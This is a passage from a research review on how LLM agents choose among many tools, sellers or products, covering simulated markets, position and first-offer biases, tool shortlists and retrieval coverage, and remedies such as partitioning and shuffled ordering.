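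Kamiński and colleagues found that look-alike tools did no more harm than random ones, contrary to what they expected. In small sets, GLM-5.1 solved 59% of 350 tasks with random extra tools and 56% with look-alikes chosen to mislead it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 55% with random tools and 58% with look-alikes. This seems to conflict with the results of Li and of Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor. Part of the reason may be that these models are newer, but the scoring is also more lenient. About 15% of the required tool calls could be made with any of several tools, and extra calls carried no penalty, so an agent could try a look-alike, see that the result was wrong and still finish the task.

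## Simulated markets: agents that search, ask and buy

An agent that orders the wrong dinner has spent its customer's money, whereas one that calls the wrong tool can often try another for free. Simulated markets let researchers measure that loss in dollars. The agent also decides how many sellers to approach before it buys.

### Three hundred restaurants

Bansal and colleagues ran their simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, with 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by its own agent. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and home-improvement contractors in another. In the restaurant version, each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music. The search results show only restaurant names and short descriptions, which contain phrases like "vibrant flavors" and rarely make clear whether a restaurant serves a particular dish,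 such as flautas. To find out, the customer's agent has to ask the restaurant's agent, which can then send a proposal.

The researchers score each purchase with the formula

utility = V × F − P

where P is the price paid and V is what a satisfactory meal is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the dishes. F is 1 if the order includes every dish and the restaurant has every amenity, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dishes cost $11 on average, so that V is $22. Paying $10 at a restaurant that has everything gives a utility of $12. Paying $10 at one without live music gives −$10, and buying nothing gives zero. At an average price, then, an agent should buy only if it thinks the order is more likely than not to meet every requirement.

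Consumer welfare is the total utility of all the customers. The team ran the market with different limits on the number of search results, from 3 to 100, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the approximate welfare per customer in the restaurant market, which had 100 customers. The best possible result was about $22.

| Model | Welfare per customer, 3 results | Welfare per customer, 100 results | Messages per customer as results increase |
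|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $18.50 | $17.00 | Stay at 5 to 10 |
| GPT-4o | $15.50 | $14.50 | Stay at 5 to 10 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | $17.00 | $13.50 | Rise from about 5 to over 110 |
| GPT-5 | $20.00 | $11.00 | Rise to about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $18.00 | $6.00 | Stay at 10 to 15 |

Every model did worse with 100 results than with 3. The reported loss was 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. With five runs, GPT-4o's loss could easily be chance, but the other two could not plausibly be. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may not show how well it does with more. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

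Welfare alone doesn't show whether customers bought the wrong meal or bought nothing. Suppose a typical order costs $20, so that a right order gains about $20 and a wrong one loses about $20. Claude's $6 per customer could then mean that 65% of customers got the right meal and 35% got the wrong one, which would be a failure to choose well. It could equally mean that 30% got the right meal and 70% got nothing, which would look like deferral. The paper doesn't report how many customers bought nothing at each number of results, so we can't tell which case is closer.

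### Looking further and doing worse

In a talk about the project, the team blamed the drop on too little exploration, since agents had more businesses to choose from but contacted only a few. Most of the models did contact only a few, but contacting more evidently wasn't enough to prevent the drop. Gemini wrote to every business on its list and still lost about a fifth of its welfare, and GPT-5 sent several times as many messages as GPT-4.1 and lost far more.

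Which businesses an agent contacts seems to matter more. GPT-4.1 sent few messages at any list length and lost little, so it must have picked businesses fairly well from their descriptions or their order in the list. Claude Sonnet 4 also sent few messages, but Bansal and colleagues report that with long lists it often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted.

The paper's fuller explanation is a hypothesis. When an agent writes to more businesses that are a poor fit, their replies fill its context and make the first proposals to arrive more likely to be poor. An agent inclined to accept the first proposal it gets will then often accept a poor one.

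### The first proposal

That inclination was very strong in a separate experiment, in which the researchers recorded whether agents paid for the first, second or third proposal they received. GPT-4o took the first every time in some conditions. In one set of results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first 93% of the time, Gemini-2.5-Flash 87% and the open model GPT-OSS-20b 80%. The lowest share was 60%, for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, and it took the third proposal 13% of the time. These shares are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 purchases. That makes GPT-4.1's preference uncertain, but the models' overall preference for the first proposal is clear.

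The order of the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions on the list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini chose each position about equally often. Only the small model Qwen3-4B had a clear preference for one position, the last.

Taking the first proposal hurts the customer only if another proposal is better. Even when prices differ, the possible saving in this market is small, because the researchers built only about three restaurants around each customer's order and gave only some of those the right amenities. Claude's loss of $12 per customer is too large to come from paying slightly too much for the right meal, so it must come mostly from wrong orders or no order.

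A proposal lists dishes and prices but not amenities, so an agent that pays at once may never have asked about the live music. This would explain how a habit of accepting early offers leads to wrong orders, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

GPT-4o's results also count against the first-proposal habit as the main cause. GPT-4o had the habit in its most extreme form, yet it lost the least welfare of the five models as the list grew. So the habit probably does serious harm only when an agent has also written to the wrong businesses. A direct test would be to make agents wait for every reply before paying and see whether long lists still lowered welfare.

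Selling agents can also settle too early. In one negotiation from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an agent had an item listed at $34.99 and three possible buyers, who had to open with nearly identical low bids. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer who opened highest, at $10.50, and never approached the other two. That buyer could afford $25.40, while one of the others could afford $40.11. After training on such negotiations, the agent quoted its list price to all three before settling on one. This is only one example, but it suggests that training can remove the habit.

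A first offer can also influence the price, apart from any effect on the choice of partner. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the opening offer in a simulated market pulled later offers toward it, even those from agents on the other side, who had no need to beat it.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) tested whether models can weigh another look against an immediate decision, using a game in which one of several boxes holds a prize. The agent can name a box at once or open one to check, but each check multiplies the final reward by a factor γ. With two boxes, a 60% chance that the prize is in the first, and γ at 0.9, guessing earns 0.6 on average. Checking earns 0.9, because opening one box reveals where the prize is. Even small models could reason about this trade-off in the game, but models struggled with it in two more realistic tasks. The trade-off is even easier in Magentic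 Marketplace, where the utility formula doesn't penalize messages. An agent there should keep asking until it is sure, as long as the extra replies don't confuse it.

### Is it a paradox of choice?

Bansal and colleagues call their result a "paradox of choice". The label fits in one respect, because the value of the choice fell as well as the hit rate, even though an agent could have ignored every result after the third.

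But nearly all the extra results were bad. The researchers designed the orders so that no customer's order was contained in another's, so a restaurant built for one customer will rarely suit anyone else. A list of 100 therefore contains about three restaurants built for the customer and 97 built for other people. With only 3 results, GPT-5 achieved $20 of a possible $22, so it must usually have found a suitable restaurant among them. The other 97 results could have added at most $2 per customer.

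Longer lists would lower welfare in such a market even if an agent's judgment stayed the same. Suppose an agent can't tell from the descriptions which restaurants suit its customer, so it writes to up to five at random. If its list has only the three restaurants built for that customer, it reaches them all, but if the list has 100 restaurants including those three, it reaches at least one of them only 14% of the time. The real agents did much better, presumably because they learned something from the descriptions and because a search that matches menus tends to put the best matches first.

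Longer lists of health plans in Oregon did harm for much the same reason. In the jam study, by contrast, nobody had reason to think that the 18 extra flavors were worse than the first six. To show that more options alone make agents choose worse, an experimenter would have to keep the proportion of suitable restaurants constant as the list grew. In that market, an error-prone chooser should gain from a longer list, so a fall in welfare would be strong evidence of overload. Bansal and colleagues didn't run this version, and they suggest that the effect may come from their design and the limitations of current agents rather than from agent markets in general.

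The comparison with people is also imperfect. The paper describes the agents as satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. People do this too, but satisficing should keep them from choosing worse when the list is long, because a fixed standard works as well for 24 jams as for 6 of the same quality. A careful satisficer in the restaurant market would reject a proposal from a place without live music and keep looking. Agents that pay for the wrong meal have stopped early without checking that the offer was good enough.

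Better search results did help. When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came very close to the best possible welfare. These agents could ask the right questions and choose well once they had a short list of plausible sellers.

### Shopping from a fixed page

Most studies of shopping agents skip the search and show the agent a page of products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that displays eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure how each affected the agent's choices.

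All three models in the main experiment preferred the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 favored the two middle columns, GPT-4.1 the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. The researchers estimate that a product Claude chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini.

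Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when the agents received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page, so it doesn't come from how they process images. But an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the bias isn't stable.

Some of the tests had a correct option. In one, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. When the discount was 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o about 25%. Errors were less common with larger discounts and newer models. A customer whose agent misses a 1% discount pays only 1% too much, but the position bias could cost far more if it leads an agent to choose an expensive product over an equally good cheap one.

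The page always had eight products, so the experiment doesn't show what happens as the number of products grows. A bias toward the top row would probably do more harm on a longer page, because the chance that the best product is in that row falls from 50% with eight products to 5% with 80.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), in which 28 models booked hotel rooms in New York, did vary the number of options, though only between two, three and five. Five small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, nearly always took the first hotel in the list, even when there were only two. Overload can't explain that failure, since a choice needs at least two options. Kireyev treats the tendency to take the first proposal in Magentic Marketplace as the same kind of problem, which a model has to overcome before its choices reveal any preferences.

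The other 23 models' choices depended on the options they were given. Kireyev used each model's choices between pairs of hotels to estimate how much price, reviews and other features affected its decisions, then used those estimates to predict its choices from new lists of five. For the models tested, the predictions were right 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the model's pick was among the top two predictions 66% to 84% of the time. So these features seem to have affected the models' choices in much the same way with five options as with two. Models that read the options chose the first of five only 2% to 10% of the time, less than the 20% expected if choices were spread evenly across positions. By contrast, Lin and colleagues found that models mostly chose early options from lists of 80 and 160.

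On the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night. Phi-4 Mini averaged $393, but its hotels had better reviews. The study's prompts didn't include the traveler's preferences, so we can't say which model chose worse, and the study can't measure how good the choices were at any list length.

Another study compared shopping agents with people. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed product details in a web store and recorded how the agents' choices shifted. An MIT Media Lab summary reports over 80,000 experiments with 17 agents. Order, ratings and prices affected the agents' choices strongly and people's choices far less. A shopper often benefits from being sensitive to price, but not from being sensitive to order.

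### Leaving without buying

The closest test of whether agents show the same choice overload as people would measure deferral or satisfaction, as most research on people does. No published experiment seems to have let a buying agent choose nothing and recorded how often it did so as the number of products grew. Allouah and colleagues told their agents to select one product, and Kireyev's prompt said that the agent must choose. Agents in Magentic Marketplace were free not to pay, and Qwen3-14b often stopped before paying for anything. The researchers attributed this to the model's weak reasoning. The model also bought things it had no reason to buy, so caution is an unlikely explanation.

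*A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) describes a method that would suit models. The experimenter adds products to a list while keeping the same default, which here would be to buy nothing. Overload occurs if the chooser picks the default more often as the list grows, which someone with fixed preferences who compares every option would never do.

The same paper argues that experiments on people use too strict a test for overload. In the jam study, about 12% of passers-by bought from the table with 6 jams. If each further group of 6 independently had the same 12% chance of including a jam that a shopper would buy, 40% should have bought from a table with 24 jams. Purchases could then fall well below 40% without dropping below 12%, and the usual comparison would miss the overload. Independence is a strong assumption, as the paper acknowledges, because a person in a hurry won't buy any jam.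 With a model, an experimenter could avoid the assumption by testing the same request on every subset of the list.

*Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes Hesitator, a language model agent that stands in for a human customer. Hesitator accepted recommendations less often as their number increased. But its designers built it to imitate human hesitation and judged it partly by whether it reproduced the findings of consumer psychology, so its behavior isn't evidence that an ordinary buying agent would hesitate.

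There doesn't seem to be a test of satisfaction either. A researcher could ask a model how pleased it was with its purchase, but it is unclear what the answer would measure. Confidence is easier to check, because a model can state how likely its choice is to be right, and the experimenter can compare that with how often the model is right. In the nearest evidence, Lin and colleagues found that the score for the correct option fell as lists grew, but that score is internal to the model and isn't a stated confidence. If the optimizer's curse applies to models as it does to analysts, a model's stated confidence should fall more slowly than its accuracy, so it would be most overconfident on the longest lists.

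## Remedy trials: showing the agent fewer options

Some agents in Magentic Marketplace did almost as well as possible when researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the best matches in advance, so developers use a search step that compares the request with the description of every option and produces a shortlist of likely matches. The model then picks from the shortlist. Most trials of this design involve tools.

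### Coverage times hit rate

The agent gets the right tool only if the search step puts it on the shortlist (coverage) and the model then picks it, so

success rate = coverage × hit rate within the shortlist

The hit rate here counts only requests whose shortlist includes the correct tool. A longer shortlist raises coverage but usually lowers the hit rate.

Suppose an agent has 160 tools, one of which is correct. The coverage figures below are invented, and the hit rates come from the signal-detection formula with d′ = 3.

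| Tools shown (K) | Coverage | Hit rate within the shortlist | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 100% | 65% |
| 5 | 92% | 95% | 87% |
| 20 | 97% | 85% | 82% |
| 160 | 100% | 62% | 62% |

The agent does better when shown 5 tools than when shown 1 or all 160. Showing 20 tools instead of 5 raises coverage by about a twentieth but cuts the hit rate by about a tenth, so the agent does worse overall.

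This example overstates the benefit of a shortlist, because it assumes that the wrong tools on it are no more confusing than average. A search step keeps the tools that look most like the request, so the wrong tools it keeps tend to be those a model confuses with the right one. If the search step ranked tools exactly as the model does, the shortlist would always include the tool the model would have picked from the full list. Shortening the list would then change nothing, unless long lists also make the model worse at choosing. A search step can therefore raise accuracy only by removing wrong tools that the model would have picked, or by shortening a list that is long enough to impair the model's choices.

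### Fifteen tools out of 3,616

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage and hit rate separately on 3,616 tools for managing Alibaba's cloud computing services. Most of the team works for Alibaba and built the search system being tested. The success rate in the last row below is coverage multiplied by hit rate.

| Tools shown (K) | Coverage | Hit rate within the shortlist | Success rate |
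|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 75.7% |
| 15 | 98.2% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| 50 | 98.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% |

An intermediate K is again best, but only slightly. Adding 35 tools to a shortlist of 15 lowered the hit rate by 2 points, presumably because the closest competitors were already among the 15. Cutting the shortlist to 5 lowered success by nearly 6 points. A developer who is unsure of the right length therefore loses less accuracy by showing somewhat too many tools than too few.

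The team couldn't compare these shortlists with the full catalog, because 752 tools were already too many to fit in the model's context. On ToolBench, a public collection of web services, they could show the model every tool. With all the tools in the prompt, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640, lower than with any search method they tried. With a ToolBench catalog of 480 tools, a shortlist of 15 gave 94.4% accuracy.

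By the signal-detection formula, a chooser that scores 92.4% with 15 options should score about 59% with 640 if its d′ stays the same. The model's score fell only to 78.2%, so the fall isn't evidence that the long list impaired its judgment. Most of the added tools were probably too unlike the request to be plausible choices. The shortlist still helped, so the search step probably removed some wrong tools that the model would have picked.

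Lengthening the list of cloud tools also raised, from 8% to 19%, the share of requests on which the model called no tool, which looks like deferral. With 372 tools in the prompt, choosing one took 56 seconds and about 506,000 tokens on average, compared with 6 seconds and 21,000 tokens for a shortlist of 15.

The search method matters as much as the number of tools it returns. On the full cloud catalog, searching by meaning alone gave 83.1% coverage, and searching by exact words alone gave 67.7%. Combining the two gave 98.2%, because word matching catches product and resource names that a search by meaning tends to mix up. The combination raised the success rate from 72.1% to 81.6%. Another search model, trained on ToolBench, had nearly perfect coverage there but only 78.6% on the cloud catalog.

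Coverage on one catalog therefore poorly predicts coverage on another. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports 97.1% coverage when showing 3 of 121 tools. An agent using those shortlists could pick the right tool at most 97.1% of the time, and its actual success rate also depends on how well its model chooses among the three.

### A measure of list length, and a list that adapts

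Coverage on its own rewards long lists, because even a random list will include the correct option if it is long enough. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this with a measure they call bits-over-random:

bits = log₂(coverage / chance coverage)

With one correct tool among N, a random list of K tools includes it with probability K/N. Each bit in the search step's score represents a doubling of coverage relative to chance. For example, a keyword search that returns 5 of 370 tools might have 84.2% coverage. Chance would give 1.4%, so the search scores 6.0 bits. A list of 50 with 90.8% coverage scores only 2.7 bits, because chance would give 13.5%.

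Once coverage is above 50%, doubling the list always lowers the score, because coverage can't double. So the measure favors short lists whether or not the model has trouble with long ones. The score reflects how selective the search step is, not how well the agent performs.

Showing the whole catalog always scores zero, since a random list of every tool is the same list. Even a model that never made a mistake would score zero, so the zero for the agent with 58 tools doesn't explain why such agents pick wrongly, as Repantis, Singh and colleagues take it to. Their experiment with documents is better evidence. A model classified messages from internet newsgroups with the help of either 10 or 100 retrieved messages. Its accuracy fell from 66% with 10 messages to 50% with 100 using one search method, and from 68% to 58% using another. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so the drops amount to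 eight questions and five.

In the study that tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on shortlists, three of the same researchers and another colleague used the measure to train a small program that decides how many tools to show for each request. The program goes down the search results one at a time and chooses whether to stop. If the final list includes the correct tool, the program scores log₂(N/K) points, where N is the total number of tools and K is the number on the list. Otherwise it scores zero. With 370 tools, a successful list of 2 scores 7.5 points and one of 20 scores 4.2. The program should therefore learn to stop early when the top result is clearly ahead and to continue when it isn't.

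Repantis and colleagues then had Claude pick from the adaptive lists and from lists of fixed length, on 120 requests.

| List | Average number of tools | Coverage | Hit rate within the list | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top result only | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Fixed at five | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

They highlight the rise in the hit rate from 87.1% to 93.1%, but multiplying the hit rate by coverage puts the adaptive list 1.6 points behind. That gap is about two requests, so neither list is clearly better. Showing only the top result gives the lowest success rate in the table but the highest chance-corrected score, 7.9 bits.

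Even the hit rates aren't a fair comparison, because each excludes the requests where that list missed the right tool. The adaptive list missed more of the hard ones, so Claude's hit rate with that list covers an easier mix of requests. For the 23 requests where the search step ranked the right tool second to fifth, the adaptive list included it 62.3% of the time and Claude then picked it 76.8% of the time, for an overall success rate of 48%. The fixed list always included it, and Claude picked it 61% of the time.

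Improving the search step helped much more than improving the list length. When the researchers searched by meaning instead of by keyword, the hit rates were 96.1% for the adaptive list and 84.6% for the fixed five. If coverage was the same as in their main test of that search method (85.0% for the adaptive list and 97.5% for the fixed five), both lists had a success rate of about 82%, about 10 points higher than with keyword search.

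On ToolBench, the adaptive list included the right tool for 61.9% of requests, compared with 64.7% for the fixed list of five. The researchers point to the adaptive list's advantage on hard requests, where the search step ranked the right tool 6th to 20th. It included the right tool for 16.7% of these, while a list of five always missed it. But there were only 76 hard requests, so the adaptive list gained about 13, and it lost about 30 of the 116 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth. A fixed list of 20 included the right tool for 77.3% of all requests. The study didn't test how well a model picks from any of these ToolBench lists, so the best list length for ToolBench is unknown.

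### Which models gain

*RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) reports one of the largest gains. Qwen-max had to choose an MCP server for web-search tasks. It chose the right one 13.6% of the time from the full list, 18.2% when a keyword filter first shortened the list, and 43.1% when a search by meaning did.

In the condition that scored 43.1%, however, the search step passed on only its top result, so the model had no choice to make. The figure is in effect the search step's coverage at K = 1. It shows that the search step chose better than the model did, though it still missed the right server more than half the time, and it leaves open whether the model chooses better from a short list. The full-list prompts also averaged only 2,134 tokens, which is short for a list of tools, so something besides the number of options may have gone wrong.

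Anthropic's tool search typically loads three to five tools. Anthropic reports that, in internal tests with large tool libraries, the search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer and stronger Opus 4.5. The company didn't give the number of tools or tasks.

With tool search, Opus 4.5 gained 8.6 points, about a third of the weaker Opus 4's 25, but it also had fewer errors to remove. Tool search eliminated 49% of Opus 4's errors and 42% of Opus 4.5's, so relative to the number of errors, it helped the stronger model nearly as much. If tool search removed about 40% of the errors of a model that already picks correctly 95% of the time, the gain would be 2 points.

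Some models have no accuracy to gain from seeing fewer tools. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, tested four models on 102 made-up tasks involving calendars, email and files. With all 100 tools in view, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite finished every task, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, finished 48%.

Their remedy, called minimal tool filtering, shows the agent only the tool it needs next. Each tool has a note listing the information it requires and produces. To move a dentist appointment, for example, the agent needs the appointment's ID, so the filter first shows a tool that searches the calendar, then one that updates an event. The table gives the average results of the four models.

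| Tools shown at each step | Tasks finished | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| Top 5 by keyword | 61% | 4,407 |
| Top 10 by keyword | 72% | 5,039 |
| Every tool that could run at that point (about 6) | 65% | 4,354 |
| Only the next tool needed | 99% | 2,405 |

Minimal filtering raised Haiku's score from 48% to 94%. But when the filter shows only one tool, the model has no choice to make and only fills in the inputs. The filter could select the right tool because the researchers had written the notes describing the tools by hand and supplied the goal of every task. The result is good evidence for planning the steps in ordinary software when somebody can describe the tools that precisely, but it doesn't tell us much about whether models choose better from short lists.

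The keyword lists are closer to what most developers could build, and agents did worse with them than with all 100 tools. Lengthening the lists from 5 tools to 10 helped, which suggests that the needed tool was often missing.

### When the needed tool never reaches the model

A missing tool is most harmful in long tasks. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 47 tasks in simulated apps, such as those for messaging, shopping and flights, with about 300 tools. The hardest tasks need more than 30 different tools. The researchers compared agents that saw every tool, agents that saw only the 30 or 60 tools most similar to the request, and agents that searched for tools as they worked.

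| Model | All tools | 30 tools | 60 tools | Own searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 13.5% | 27.7% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 11.3% | 24.8% | 25.5% |

With 47 tasks, each figure is uncertain by 10 points or more, but both models did worse with every kind of shortlist. This is probably because many of the needed tools are unrelated to the wording of the request. To send a message, an agent may first have to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact. A search for tools about sending messages won't find these, and a model that has never seen the full list may not know to look for them.

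The coverage formula also gives much lower values when a task needs several tools. If the shortlist includes each needed tool 90% of the time, independently of the others, it includes all of them 81% of the time for a task that needs two tools and 35% of the time for a task that needs ten.

Li, Yang and colleagues also varied the number of unneeded tools. The full set clearly hurt GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 performed well with it. Shortlists therefore gave Gemini and Claude little benefit to make up for the missing tools.

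Claude Opus 4 gained 25 points from searching for its tools in Anthropic's tests but lost 16 in *ComplexMCP*. The two tests used different search systems, and *ComplexMCP* relied on a small general-purpose model to judge similarity. Its tasks also depend unusually heavily on tools that the request doesn't mention. Whether search helps seems to depend at least as much on the search system and the tasks as on the model choosing the tools.

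The cloud study found the same weakness. Creating a load balancer on Alibaba's service, for instance, requires setting up a network first. On the full catalog, a single search returned all the prerequisite tools for only 24.5% of requests, and letting the model search again raised that to 56.1%. For chains of five or more tools, neither method ever found them all. Li, Song and colleagues wrote a program that works out in advance which tools produce the IDs that other tools need, and adds those tools to the shortlist. It completed every chain, but the team seems to have defined the chains by the same dependencies, so a perfect score was nearly guaranteed. *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) instead has the search step score whole sets of tools rather than one tool at a time.

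Some requests contain almost no information that the search step can use. Alibaba's customers sometimes enter only an ID, such as a server's, and no tool's description resembles a string of digits. On one set of customers' requests, coverage with 15 tools was 80.8%. It rose to 99.7% after a language model rewrote the requests using rules that link each ID format to a kind of resource.

A shortlist also excludes tools whose usefulness nobody foresaw. A search based on the original request would probably have left out the web-fetching tool that Claude used as a workaround in MCPVerse. An agent that can search again may still find such a tool, but each search adds another exchange with the model. Its failed attempts also stay in the context, where they may mislead it later. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) describes a method in which the agent tries out candidate tools in separate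 branches and brings back only the useful results. The method helps less when a task needs the results of every candidate.

### Reports from working products

Companies that run agents have mostly chosen to show them fewer tools. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that accuracy falls when more than 30 to 50 tools are loaded at once. Its tool search is on by default and loads up to five tools per search. The company notes that loading every tool is usually faster when there are fewer than about ten.

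Anthropic doesn't give the data behind its figure of 30 to 50 tools, and the figure can't be a fixed limit, because Claude Sonnet 4 did as well in MCPVerse with 220 tools as with only those it needed. The figure is more useful as a sign of when a developer should start testing.

Some products shorten the text the model reads without removing any options. According to Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026), the coding assistant's model sees the name and description of every tool, but loads the long specification of a tool's inputs only when it needs that tool. The number of options, N, stays the same, so the model still has to choose among similar tools. The stated benefit is lower token use.

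*How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* reports that GitHub shortened Copilot's list of built-in tools from 40 to 13 and sorted the rest into four groups that the model can open. Success on coding benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 percentage points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a test comparing versions among real users, responses arrived 400 milliseconds sooner on average.

This is the best evidence from a deployed product, because GitHub compared the long and short lists on the same benchmarks. But GitHub chose the 13 tools partly using performance data. If some of that data came from those benchmarks, the gain would be smaller on new tasks. The test with real users measured speed, and GitHub doesn't report whether the shorter list improved the results of their tasks.

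Grouping tools wastes steps when the model opens the wrong groups. When asked to fix a bug and merge the fix, Copilot's model would often open the search tools, then the documentation tools, then the local version-control tools, before reaching the group with the merge tool. GitHub therefore added a search step that predicts which tools a request will need and shows them from the start. In benchmarks, the right tool was visible from the start 94.5% of the time with this method, 87.5% when a language model chose the tools, and 69.0% with the fixed default list.

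Vercel, a web hosting company, reports a larger effect for an agent that answers employees' questions about company data. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) says the company replaced 18 specialized tools with a single one that runs commands on a computer. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the agent became 3.5 times as fast. Vercel presents this as a lesson that too many tools confuse an agent.

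Vercel changed more than the number of tools. It also dropped much of its elaborate prompting and gave the model direct access to the files that describe the data. A tool that can run any command allows far more actions than 18 specialized ones, so the agent ended up with more options if we count actions instead of tools. The old tools may simply have been badly suited to the job.

Before-and-after reports like Vercel's can't isolate the effect of the number of tools, because a company that redesigns an agent changes many things at once. They are also a biased sample, since a company that removed half its tools and saw no difference has little reason to write about it.

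Another case from GitHub shows how much the surrounding instructions can matter. *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that reviews got worse when the company's code-reviewing agent switched from its own tools for exploring code to a set it shared with other agents. The team kept the new tools and fixed the problem by changing the workflow around them.

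## Remedy trials: comparing in stages, shuffling the order and reasoning longer

A developer who doesn't trust a search step to keep the right tool can show the model every tool and change how it compares them. The model can compare a few at a time, see the list in several orders, or reason longer before it answers.

### Sixteen groups of ten

Partitioning works like a knockout tournament. The developer splits the N options into groups of K and has the model pick one from each group. The winners form new groups, and this repeats until one option remains. With 160 options in groups of ten, the first round has 16 groups. The 16 winners make two groups of eight, and the model then chooses between the two finalists. That takes 16 + 2 + 1 = 19 calls to the model.

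The correct option has to win all three rounds, so the hit rates multiply. The table uses the signal-detection formula with d′ = 3.

| Round | Options in the group | Hit rate | Chance that the correct option is still in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | 92% | 83% |
| 3 | 2 | 98% | 81% |

A single pass over all 160 would succeed 62% of the time. The tournament easily beats that, even though it can fail in any of its three rounds. If every round had the same hit rate, that rate would have to be above 85% for the tournament to beat the single pass.

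This chooser judges options equally well in short and long lists. It gains from the tournament because the calculation assumes new random errors in every round, so a distractor that wins its first group by luck has to be lucky twice more. If the model overrates the same distractor every time it reads it, that distractor will win every group it is in, the tournament will end with the same pick as the single pass, and the success rate will stay at 62%. Partitioning can therefore help if a model's mistakes vary from one prompt to the next, or if long lists impair its judgment, but not if it consistently misunderstands what an option does.

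### Partitioning and shuffling with 160 options

Lin and colleagues tried partitioning and shuffled-order inference. In shuffled-order inference, the model picks from the full list several times, with the options in a different random order each time. If its picks differ, it makes a final choice among them. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA with 160 options.

| Method | Accuracy | Calls per question | Seconds per question |
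|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Partitioning | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |
| Shuffled orders | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |

Lin and colleagues say that both methods added roughly 20 points on HotpotQA and on diagnosis, but in this comparison partitioning added only 13.5. The partitioning probably used groups of five, since those need exactly 42 calls (32 + 7 + 2 + 1). In another test, groups of 10 and 20 did better than smaller ones.

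The result for shuffling is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated it across five random seeds, with the same task, model and number of options, accuracy averaged 54.4% and hardly varied between seeds. That is 22 points below the figure in the table, and lower than the single pass. The two figures can't come from the same procedure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both methods also beat the single pass on long lists with Qwen3-30B and Phi-4-mini, so they probably help, but the size of the gain is unclear.

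More calls don't necessarily mean more reading or more time. The model reads about 200 option descriptions (160 + 32 + 7 + 2) when the options are split into groups of five, but 800 when it sees the full list in five shuffled orders. The small groups in a round can also run at the same time, which helps to explain why 42 calls took less time than 6.

Shuffling mainly targets the models' preference for early options. If a model seriously considers only the first fifth of a list, the correct option has a 20% chance of being there in one random order, and a 67% chance of being there at least once in five. More orders help only up to a point, because each one can also bring another distractor into the final choice. Lin and colleagues found that a moderate number of orders worked best. As N grew, the correct option was more likely to reach the final choice along with rivals, so the result depended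 more on that choice.

Partitioning has the opposite weakness, because the model can't go back to an option it rejected in an early round. The correct option reached the final round less often as N grew. The advantage of larger groups is harder to explain. If the model's errors were random and independent in each round, groups of five should do slightly better than groups of ten, about 84% against 81%. Perhaps the model makes some mistakes whatever the group size, so the extra rounds that smaller groups need give it more chances to make one.

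### Choosing a category first

Partitioning can use arbitrary groups, whereas hierarchical routing sorts the options by meaning. The model first picks a category, then an option within it. Li tested this with up to 120 skills in groups of three near-synonyms. On the larger libraries, accuracy rose from about 45% to 83–85% for GPT-4o-mini and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o.

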